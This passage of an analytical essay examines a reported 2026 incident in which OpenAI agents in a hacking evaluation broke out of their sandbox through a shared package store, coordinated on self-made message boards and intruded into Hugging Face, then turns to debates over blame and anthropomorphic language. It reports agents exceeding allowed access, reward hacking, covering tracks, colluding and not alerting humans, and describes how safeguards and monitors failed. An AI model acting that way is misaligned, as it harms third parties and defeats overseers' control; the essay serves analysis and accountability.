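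Others chose one side more firmly. Common Dreams quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute as saying that "the AI itself was the attacker". *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, blamed OpenAI's decision to assess the risk only once, at the start, when it should have reassessed each time the agents gained a new capability. This is a good criticism, since the agents went from no internet access to administrator control of another company's machines without anybody at OpenAI asking whether the test should continue.

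Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the research centre where Shea-Blymyer works, offered a different explanation. In *Helen Toner* (2026), she wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". She pointed to the strong tendency of today's agents to reward hack, including by deleting data they were not supposed to touch and covering their tracks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research similarly said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that society does not currently know how to make such agents fully safe.

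This is the current-methods claim, and Toner did not use it to excuse OpenAI. She argued that outsiders should inspect how companies use their most advanced models internally, as they already inspect banks and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Her argument makes OpenAI's position worse in one respect, because if the whole industry expected something like this, OpenAI had reason to plan for it.

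But "prevent it" could mean preventing this intrusion or preventing every intrusion of its kind. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, while Toner says nobody knows how to prevent such things, and both claims may be true.

### "Warning shot" and "outlier"

OpenAI's August post lists four patterns of misbehaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI also concedes that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests and had responded poorly to early signs. This explanation is much fuller than July's and attributes the intrusion partly to the models and partly to the company.

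The post calls the event a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, agreed and thought it might be the last such warning people get. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the post, instead describes "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A reader of the post would expect more such events, while a reader of the report might attribute this one to bad luck.

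OpenAI can consistently say both, because an unlikely combination can expose a common weakness. But the factors that combined were not very rare. OpenAI writes that reward hacking occurs in all current leading language models, and it had trained the research model to be persistent. The message board was not a fluke either, since agents built one in May and, after OpenAI wiped it, two more on 8 July. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had started another about five hours earlier.

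In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) in September, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, still called the emphasis on the machines the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. Two days earlier, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One way to assess both positions is to ask, for each of OpenAI's choices, whether the intrusion would have happened without it.

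### Would it have happened anyway?

**Reduced safeguards.** OpenAI had a good reason to turn off its classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have blocked the test too. The need to omit the other protections its customers get is less obvious. These include standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. When OpenAI later ran the test with its product software and standing instructions, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more.

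That would probably have prevented this intrusion, but a small calculation shows why it might not prevent the next. Suppose that OpenAI launches 20,000 agents and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a way out. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 ≈ 98 per cent.

One agent is enough, because it can post the method for the others. Cutting each agent's odds a hundredfold lowers the probability of an accident in a single test to about 4 per cent, but the probability of at least one accident in fifty such tests is still about 86 per cent. The odds are invented, though OpenAI did launch at least tens of thousands of agents. At that scale, a company can still have an accident every few years, or sooner if it tests often, even with a safeguard that makes each agent much safer.

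OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should be expected to detect it. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the 27 June alert had already shown that this was not guaranteed.

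**Impossible tasks.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The figures may differ because models "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating; OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent got its flag.

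Without these impossible tasks, the main board might never have existed, because the agent that started it asked for help only after concluding that its own task was impossible. But a company can't remove every such task. The ones in May were accidents, caused by files the agents could not reach, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes such faults hard to avoid. Customers will also ask for impossible things. OpenAI has more control over how an agent responds to such tasks, and it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

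**The shared package store** is the most clearly decisive choice. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken control of the machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the store, which also let agents find one another and pass on what they had learned. If OpenAI had given each agent a separate store with no internet connection, the July attack could not have happened as it did.

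The arrangement also made OpenAI's protections look stronger than they were. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand. If all three depend on the same package store, a single flaw in it can defeat them together, and they may all fail as often as one time in ten. OpenAI's report calls for overlapping controls that do not rely on one another. The company could not have known about every flaw in the store, some of which were new to the store's maker. But by 6 July it knew that its agents had attacked the store and succeeded once.

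**Training rewarded cheating.** OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. It took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time. Both agents were rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely.

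Some of this training had taken place while agents were using the first message board. When OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, it erased the messages but not whatever the model had learned during the time when leaving them worked. This may help explain why agents set up a new board so quickly.

Nobody knows whether the intrusion would have happened without those rewards, because nobody has trained the same model without them. The outside investigators could not examine the question. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so the tendency was not limited to the research model, but OpenAI made both models, and they may have learned similar behavior.

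If OpenAI had stopped the test when the alert came on 27 June, it would have ended a run in which agents already had administrator control of the store. That alone would not have prevented the July attack, which came from new runs. OpenAI did interrupt its cyber tests after the crash. The more important decision was to restart them on 7 July after closing known security holes, without working out why agents had been looking for holes. Agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. Staff had seen the message board in May and again on 27 June, but the people deciding how to respond to the crash did not understand what the board meant.

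The specific-design claim is therefore largely correct about this event. Changing the store, keeping more safeguards on or delaying the restart until OpenAI understood the problem would each probably have prevented it. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its customers' safeguards would have worked. But OpenAI also revealed that its staff had missed warnings for six weeks, which it had an interest in withholding.

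### What the choices do not explain

The agents got out through a package store, which explains how they reached Hugging Face but not why hundreds of them, working on different tasks, treated the break-in as a joint project.

OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, but through an official tool and on parts of the same task. On the message board, agents helped strangers with tasks that were not their own. One with a large budget assigned work to hundreds of others. They invented mailboxes when the board became too crowded, and rules for putting another agent's plan on hold or vetoing it. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, they began to sign important messages cryptographically. (The system worked imperfectly. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and went ahead when nobody answered.)

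OpenAI says that training in teamwork generalised to situations it was not meant for. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the event. If developers could predict how training generalises, they could have identified the problem beforehand. The current-methods claim is about this gap between what developers reward and the behaviour they get.

Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Archer and Suhendra argued that a truly general intelligence would step back and question an absurd command. These agents did step back in that they raised the right objection, but most then carried on. In one case reported in OpenAI's post, an agent hesitated to do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute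 deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that did.

A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be social engineering. These agents ran on the same models as the attackers, so ability alone did not determine what an agent would do. Exposure to the board mattered greatly. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them, and most of the others probably never found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

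The intrusion partly fits the general claim. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents with many different goals would seek resources, and these agents did. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring infrastructure or credentials. The other famous prediction, self-preservation, fits much less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs and ruin their chance of passing, so that others might learn something. One that had a large budget left described its own prospects as close to zero and concluded that sacrifice was "rational."

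Bostrom's thesis is consistent with this, because ending one run may serve a goal that other runs share. But a thesis that fits both self-preservation and self-sacrifice is little help in predicting which to expect. The agents also did not try to escape in the most worrying sense. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the event an early case of AI that has "gone rogue", but notes that the models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. OpenAI could therefore shut the models down once it knew what they were doing. The intrusion does not meet the stricter definitions of loss of control, which require that people have no clear way to regain control.

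Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives an explanation that fits the evidence better than a general drive to survive. On this view, training by reward had given the models goals related to success: completing the current task, doing what had worked before, and gaining abilities that make success easier. Agents with these goals would keep attacking a problem they had already solved if they mistakenly thought the solution would not count, and they would have no particular attachment to staying switched on. The explanation depends on how developers train models, so a different method might produce different goals.

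### One accident or a pattern?

OpenAI's choices may not fully explain the intrusion, because other companies, with other staff and other package stores, have also had trouble with their agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users did not want. Anthropic's Claude models gained the unauthorised access in the four cases described earlier. Wijk and colleagues write that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber testing.

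It is hard to judge from such a list how common the problem is, because nobody has published how many agent runs produced the 44 cases. Companies also choose what to disclose. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, who said companies are under more pressure to disclose harm to third parties than trouble within their own systems. The true number of cases is therefore probably higher than the published one.

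The cases are also not independent. Anthropic's four shared one faulty test set-up. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were copies of two models reading one another's messages, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Many of the best-known cases come from tests of hacking ability, in which developers reduce safeguards and ask models to attack things. The notes in May are especially valuable evidence because they show agents breaking out of their limits while doing ordinary work.

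Recurrence rules out the simplest form of the specific-design claim, that one company was briefly careless. It is compatible with a better version, in which several companies made similar mistakes because they were all in a hurry and all ran agents in poorly isolated environments. The current-methods claim also predicts recurrence, since these companies train models in similar ways, and so does the general claim, since all the models are capable. Because all three claims predict recurrence, it can't be used to decide between them.

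The effects of OpenAI's changes are more informative. Adding safeguards to the same models made them far less likely to attack infrastructure, which counts against the idea that their ability made the behaviour unavoidable. But when OpenAI closed one route out of the sandbox, agents soon found another. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model, with different later training, found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Repairs to the agents' surroundings blocked particular routes but did not remove their tendency to look for others. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi concludes that developers need to fix the training itself, and that nobody knows how.

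These cases support the claim about current methods better than the general claim, because none involved a capable agent trained in a fundamentally different way.

OpenAI's response suggests that it did not think a faulty package store fully explained the intrusion. It rebuilt its test environments, but it also paused reward training on the latest models it planned to release. At the end of August, its largest planned reward-training run was still on hold while staff looked for more evidence that the models were aligned.

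## How blame moves from makers to machines

In its August account, OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion partly to its models and partly to its own decisions. Blame need not be divided the same way. If a storm and a careless roofer both cause a leak, people blame only the roofer. But when one cause is a machine that plans and writes, people may blame its makers less, and several writers have tried to explain how this happens.

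### Where the blame goes

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. Its software failed, but the manufacturer had chosen to rely on software for protection that physical locks had provided in earlier models. So many people had a hand in the machine and its use that no single person seemed answerable, which Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. The other three barriers are that developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer itself, and companies own software and profit from it while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

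Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers for machine learning. Bugs are even easier to treat as unavoidable when training produces behaviour that nobody wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and Nissenbaum is one of several writers who wanted to refocus attention on who must answer for what happened.

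The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In one of his examples, an elevator that learns a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on a high floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer was not careless, and it could not have predicted the delay because the elevator kept learning after it was sold. Matthias held that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, so learning machines may cause harms for which nobody is responsible. Society would then have to do without such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

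A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, and so protects the system and its makers. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes people in that position. The operators of US Patriot missiles were formally in charge, but they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and worked from displays that were confusing and often wrong.

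Technologists often talk about a product as if it had made a choice, which shifts blame to the product and leaves out their own choices. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls this "moral outsourcing". She has pointed out that nobody complains about a racist toaster, but people readily call an algorithm racist. Johnson and Verdicchio worry that talk of machine autonomy hides human autonomy, a problem they call sociotechnical blindness. People who hear only about the AI may overlook its makers before they even consider whom to blame.

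Of these writers, only Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody is responsible. The others believe that somebody still is, though Elish would look for those responsible higher up the organisation and Nissenbaum would look across all of it. If Matthias is right about a particular case, no investigation will find a culprit.

Each of these ideas applies to some part of the intrusion. One OpenAI team saw the message board in May and other people handled the crash in July, so there were many hands. Calling the event "an outlier scenario" makes it sound a little like a natural event. The on-call staff who saw no need to stop the June run would be an obvious crumple zone, although there is no sign that they had decided how many agents would share one package store. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted a message board made of folder names, which is the kind of surprise Matthias had in mind.

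### "Rogue" and "escaped"

Much of the public argument was about the phrases "went rogue" and "escaped containment", which headlines applied to OpenAI's models. In *The System From Nowhere*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) criticizes such headlines for omitting that people removed the safeguards and ran the test on a machine with a network connection. He calls the result a system from nowhere, a product that nobody seems to have designed.

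He is right about the omission, but he overcorrects when he writes that OpenAI "trained a model to find exploits and then acted surprised that it found them". The outside investigators later reported that the trouble had begun on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, adds "hallucinate" to the list of suspect words and thinks they are all convenient for AI companies. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each leave the question of responsibility open. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands with more companies involved, and it can happen without any talk of rogue machines.

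Some of the disagreement comes from the words "rogue" and "escape". A system might go rogue by acquiring an aim of its own, or by breaking its instructions while pursuing the aim its makers gave it. OpenAI's agents did the second, as do many rogue traders. When Nick Leeson's unauthorised trades ruined Barings Bank in 1995, newspapers called him a rogue trader, but that did not excuse the bank's managers, whom the official inquiry also criticised for letting him both make and settle trades. "Escape" is even less of an excuse, because gas can escape as well as prisoners, and when it does, people ask who was responsible for the pipe.

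### Two ways to explain a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had named the two sides of this quarrel decades earlier. You can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven if you know only what it is for and how somebody set it. Dennett called this way of predicting the design stance. It is little use against a good chess program, because hardly anyone could work out the program's next move from its code. It works better to suppose that the program knows the rules and wants to win, and then look for its best move, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. You can take this stance without believing that the program feels anything, since all that matters is whether treating it as having beliefs and aims gives good predictions.

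In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) accuses the AI industry of treating the intentional stance as the only explanation worth pursuing. He often uses it himself, because it can help to ask what a model is trying to do. But he thinks designers should also ask where that aim came from. When companies don't ask, he argues, they shift accountability to the machine and leave the job of limiting it to government rules that concern the product rather than the company. He also criticizes a strict design stance, because text that runs commands on a computer has effects whether or not anyone intended them, and designers don't control every output, though they do control the conditions under which a system can act.

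People in the AI industry disagree about whether to describe AI in human terms, so the claim that the industry takes only the intentional stance is hard to defend. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of DeepMind, calls AI systems "internally hollow" and "designed to follow instructions". Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that Sam Altman insists the technology is a tool, while an OpenAI researcher known as Roon recommends picturing "guys living in computers". Google DeepMind employs both Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wants AI safety researchers to drop loaded words such as "suicide", and Henry Shevlin, who warns of "insufficient anthropomorphism". Hurley found that people's employers don't predict which side they take, with Anthropic a partial exception. OpenAI's August report gave a design explanation for the agents' cheating, tracing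 it to the rewards they had received in training.

Describing a failure as a design problem can also shift blame. When Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misconfiguration, that explanation could move blame to the outside partner that had built the tests. If a system merely follows instructions, as Suleyman puts it, suspicion falls first on whoever typed them, often a customer.

### Seth and Patel

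The two stances clashed at the end of August, when Patel (2026) retold the affair in what he called plain English in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described three secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI, with agents "giddy with excitement" at finding one another. He compared one agent that coordinated the others to Philip of Macedon, and its successor to Alexander the Great. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) pointed out that the word "civilizations" appears in neither of the reports he was summarising. But according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), his version was compelling because people could understand it.

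Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called it "dangerously misleading" the next day. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of his criticism. Seth wrote that agents don't experience time, want things, work things out or die. In his view, they follow their code the way water runs downhill. He thought language that suggests otherwise mattered because it distracts people from OpenAI's lax isolation and testing, leads them to misunderstand why the agents behaved as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

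Patel answered in an addendum, which Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that if he found an alien species that behaved like this, he would not hesitate to call it a civilisation. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention "when a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

Seth's point about the giddiness is sound. One agent did write the word "Excitement", but a language model can produce that word as easily as Replit's agent produced "panicked". His comparison with water is weaker. Nobody wrote code telling the agents to build a message board, and water, unlike the agents, doesn't change course because it expects to be examined.

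Patel's essay is also a poor example of distraction, because between passages about the Macedonians he calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and says that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy" about its scoring. Readers may still remember only the parts about Alexander. The economist Christian Catalini, another of Patel's critics, wanted them to look beyond the sandbox too, at companies "locked into a race" in which security gets in the way.

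*Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* sets out a position between the two, using the example of Cutie, a robot in a story by Isaac Asimov. Cutie is convinced that "the Master demands equilibrium", and this conviction might be necessary to its behaviour even though it is completely false as an explanation of why that behaviour works. In the same way, an agent's talk of a "collective" might help produce what it does next without accurately describing what is going on inside it. If this is right, Seth is correct that the words are no evidence of feelings, but an explanation of the agent's behaviour that leaves them out misses part of the cause.

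### Advice to journalists

On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, took a position close to Seth's. It posted, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand," and told writers to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics. In July the agency had itself run a headline about OpenAI's models "going rogue", though it attributed the idea to OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) quotes the rest of the advice, to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

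*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reports, with some relish, that people at AI companies were indignant. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should pronounce confidently on metaphysics. Shevlin had found an AP film review in which Optimus Prime, a robot from the *Transformers* films, mourns and loves, and he said people routinely use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that AI systems clearly think, and that any definition of thinking must be flawed if it excludes something that solves famous mathematical problems. These men have an interest in the answer, though they could still be right.

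The stylebook's four verbs don't really belong together. "Feel" is about experience, for which there is no agreed test. "Understand" can mean being able to explain something and use it, and by that standard a system that proves hard theorems understands a good deal. In *Unconscious by default*, Fleming (2026) dismisses both people who are sure that AI is conscious and people who are sure it isn't. He expects researchers to need both psychological and computational terms for these systems, and doesn't consider that wild anthropomorphism. The more useful half of the AP's advice is to report who built the system, which is worth doing whether or not the four verbs apply to AI.

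Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, go further and would describe people, not machines, as the ones acting. This improves many sentences. "The bank used software to reject your application" is more informative than "the AI rejected your application". The intrusion is harder to describe this way. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" is misleading, since nobody at OpenAI intended it or knew about it at the time. "OpenAI turned off some safeguards and ran agents that broke into Hugging Face" is better, but it still describes the agents as acting.

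The columnist at the Columbia Journalism Review compares the agents to a young relative of hers who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. She argues that nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The comparison would hold even if the agents had aims of their own. Children do, and people still ask where the parents were when a child breaks something.

### What the word "tool" can hide

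People can also mislead by playing down what the machine did. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that the models had not developed their own agenda. He said people had created a test that measured success by achieving an objective, and had underestimated how effective the model would be. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes him in *Going rogue* and disputes almost none of the facts, but still finds the message "deeply misleading". The imaginary machine that turns the world into paperclips doesn't go rogue in Buckley's sense either, because it pursues the objective its makers gave it. People wrongly infer from "it didn't go rogue" that "there is no need to worry".

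Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes a related argument. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, once saw value in avoiding human terms for AI, so as not to absolve the people who build it. But he thinks the attack showed that companies can be responsible for models they don't fully control. He has little patience with readers who answered that the models were not sentient or had only imitated science fiction. He argues that if a system is stealing your data, you probably won't care at that moment whether it is sentient. He adds that if stories about rogue AI do help to produce the behaviour, that makes it more worrying.

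Intentional language can also help people better predict what agents will do. Someone who knew only how OpenAI scored its hacking test would have expected the agents to hand in their answers and stop. The agents kept going because they believed in a check that did not exist.

The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes with approval, mocked talk of civilisations by pointing out that agents "just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". That description is accurate, but it gives nobody a reason to expect new messages after OpenAI wiped the old ones. Someone who thought of the agents as looking for help would have expected them. Shevlin similarly complains that the word "tool" encourages people to imagine these systems as more passive than they are.

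The design stance is more useful for repairs. Willison (2026), commenting on OpenAI's timeline of the attack, suspected that things went wrong mainly because it started during a training run, with a reward signal scoring the model's performance. A company can change a reward signal, whereas describing its agents as wanting to pass does little more than help it guess what they will try next.

### Do companies profit from warnings about their own products?

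Some critics suspect that the frightening language is good for business. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that a more immediate danger than extinction is that the people building AI will decide how governments treat it. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the industry has imposed the extinction story on everybody else. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the story flatters the companies by implying that AI is dangerous precisely because special geniuses made it.

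The charge that AI companies promote their products by warning about them is plausible, because the abilities that make an AI system dangerous also make it valuable. An arms company might likewise gain by announcing that its product kills people, though a cigarette company would not.

The intrusion was not a publicity stunt, although a Swedish robotics professor suggested it might have been. Häggström and Platformer reject the idea, and Salvaggio doesn't believe it either, though he thinks OpenAI's account is spin to obscure poor security. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until adequate safeguards are in place, and the Platformer column argues that the attack seems to have shown such abilities. A company would be unlikely to stage an event that committed it to halt development. In September, according to a Reuters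 report that Salvaggio cites, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, amid fears about AI safety.

The warnings also come from other sources. Omohundro and Bostrom issued them long before companies were selling chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm of September 2026, reportedly gave up his stake in the company. Ball himself suspects that the industry's leaders now believe their own story, which would make them mistaken rather than dishonest.

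Stoller's concern about rules still holds. A company can honestly fear its product and still recommend the remedy that suits it best, so it makes sense to look at the remedy each company proposes. There is good reason for suspicion if the remedy is a set of rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow, and much less if the company proposes to give up something it could have sold. If self-interest is a reason to doubt warnings, it is also a reason to doubt reassurance. Anthropic had at least as much to gain from its August report that the risk from its models was low. In either case, the motive is a reason to check the claim, which may still be true.

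### The keeper and the tiger

Critics of words like "rogue" fear that people will excuse the maker if they think the machine did the harm. But if a man kept a tiger in his garden and it got over the fence and mauled a neighbour, nobody would blame him any less because the tiger had acted unprompted and for its own reasons. They would blame him more if he had been telling people for years that tigers always get out, because he couldn't say that he hadn't known.

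The keeper's blame also depends on what he believed about fences. Suppose a tiger has a 10 per cent chance of escaping in a year if the fence is poor, and a 1 per cent chance if it is good. A keeper with a poor fence has exposed his neighbours to a 10 per cent risk, of which 1 percentage point comes from having a tiger and 9 from the fence. If the risk is instead 10 per cent with any fence, all 10 points come from having a tiger. So believing that no fence can hold a tiger excuses the keeper for the state of his fence, but moves the blame to his decision to bring the animal home.

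The general claim, that capable systems tend to escape control however people build them, does the same for an AI company. It makes the package store and the missing safeguards less important, and the decision to build the system more important. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* has the conclusion in its title. The writer of *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the agents in thoroughly intentional terms, as having chosen loyalty to one another over humans, and then asks how that could have happened without gross negligence, malice or recklessness at OpenAI. (The post overstates the evidence when it calls the agents' decision not to tell a human unanimous. Few of them seem to have considered it at all.)

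The comparison with the tiger is generous to AI companies in one respect, because OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, while the keeper did not give the tiger its appetite. It may be unfair to them in another. A zoo that breeds an endangered species has a better reason to keep tigers than a man who likes looking at them, and a company that expects its systems to cure diseases could claim to be more like the zoo. It would then have to argue that the benefits justify the risk to people who never agreed to it, and saying "the machine did it" would not support that argument.

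A tiger can't be guilty of anything, but perhaps some future AI system could be. Even then, blaming the system wouldn't make its maker less to blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. If a museum knowingly hires a burglar as its night watchman and he steals the collection, he is fully to blame, and so is whoever hired him.

Matthias's excuse is better, because it depends on what the maker could foresee. A man who had every reason to think he was buying a house cat would be largely innocent if it turned out to be a tiger. But a keeper who knows he has a tiger is responsible for its escape even if he couldn't predict which night it would get out. OpenAI could not have foreseen that agents would use folder names as a message board, but it could foresee that agents trained by reward would go outside their limits. AI developers had long expected this, according to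 Helen Toner. A company that warns the public about uncontrollable AI can hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have known.

### What each claim does for the maker

Under the specific-design claim, only whoever made the faulty choices is to blame. Critics who want to hold companies to account often prefer this claim, and Seth's and Salvaggio's complaints about poor security rely on it. Yet of all the claims, it gives the least reason to question the decision to build the system, because if the store was the whole problem, OpenAI can build a better one and carry on.

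The current-methods claim puts more of the blame on a company's leaders. If nobody knows how to make such agents dependable, then the engineer who builds the best available sandbox has done all anyone could ask, and the people who chose to train the agents anyway have more to answer for. Elish's crumple zone shifts blame the other way, down to the staff on call. The current-methods claim increases the blame only for people who knew it or should have known it, but that now includes everyone who runs a leading AI company. The general claim increases their blame further, because if it is true, they have no better method to wait for.

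Of the four claims, only the arrival claim works as an excuse for building. The excuse is that if one company didn't build the machine, another would, and it applies whatever the machine is like. But the company still has to answer for how it built its own system.

People may still blame the machine instead of its maker, and companies may encourage them to, but it is possible to say a model went rogue and hold its maker responsible. According to thezvi, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The bill nevertheless places its duties on companies.

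## What experiments and polls show about audiences

Whether calling an AI rogue protects its maker depends partly on how people react. Researchers have run experiments measuring whom people blame, what they expect of AI and, less often, which policies they support. People gave all these answers before July 2026, so they can't show what the public thought of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Stories about one case

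The best-known research on news and responsibility concerns social problems such as poverty and crime. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar compared episodic news reports, which focus on particular people or events, with thematic ones, which describe a problem's extent and background. Viewers of thematic reports on poverty tended to blame failed government programmes or the economy, while viewers of reports about particular poor people were more likely to blame the poor. In one of his studies, *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), people from Suffolk County, New York, answered questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), he concluded that television's reliance on episodic reports obscures the connection between such problems and what political leaders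 do or fail to do.

A report about one company's agents over one weekend is episodic, while a report about how the whole industry trains agents is thematic. If people react as Iyengar's viewers did, they will blame the agents or OpenAI after reading the episodic report, and regulators and commercial pressure after reading the thematic one. Governments may therefore escape blame when coverage focuses on one company's mistakes.

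This is a guess, because OpenAI is not much like a poor family, and later research on framing is less clear. Simmons (2019) gave people accounts of a police shooting. One emphasised the officer's excellent record, and another the racial differences between the police department and the community. He expected the second to produce more blame, but the evidence for an effect was inconclusive. However, respondents' race and ideology clearly affected how they assigned blame and punishment.

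Iyengar also separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for dealing with it. Someone who believes no company could have prevented an AI incident might still expect the government to prevent the next one.

### Describing AI as an agent

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with an AI program for $432,500, after publicity that credited the program with creating it. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested the effect of such language. About 320 people, judging by the published statistics, read about how an AI artwork was made. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist that acted independently.

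Readers of the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, but they also assigned more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. The reported statistics imply shifts of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which are modest but not trivial. The result supports only half of the worry about moral outsourcing, because describing the machine as independent shifted responsibility away from its user but not its maker. OpenAI both made its agents and ran the test, so the experiment can't show whether such language would help or hurt the company.

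Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found almost no effect of human-like wording. Between January and May 2026, they collected responses from 900 people in the US and kept those from the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version of a passage states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other states that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

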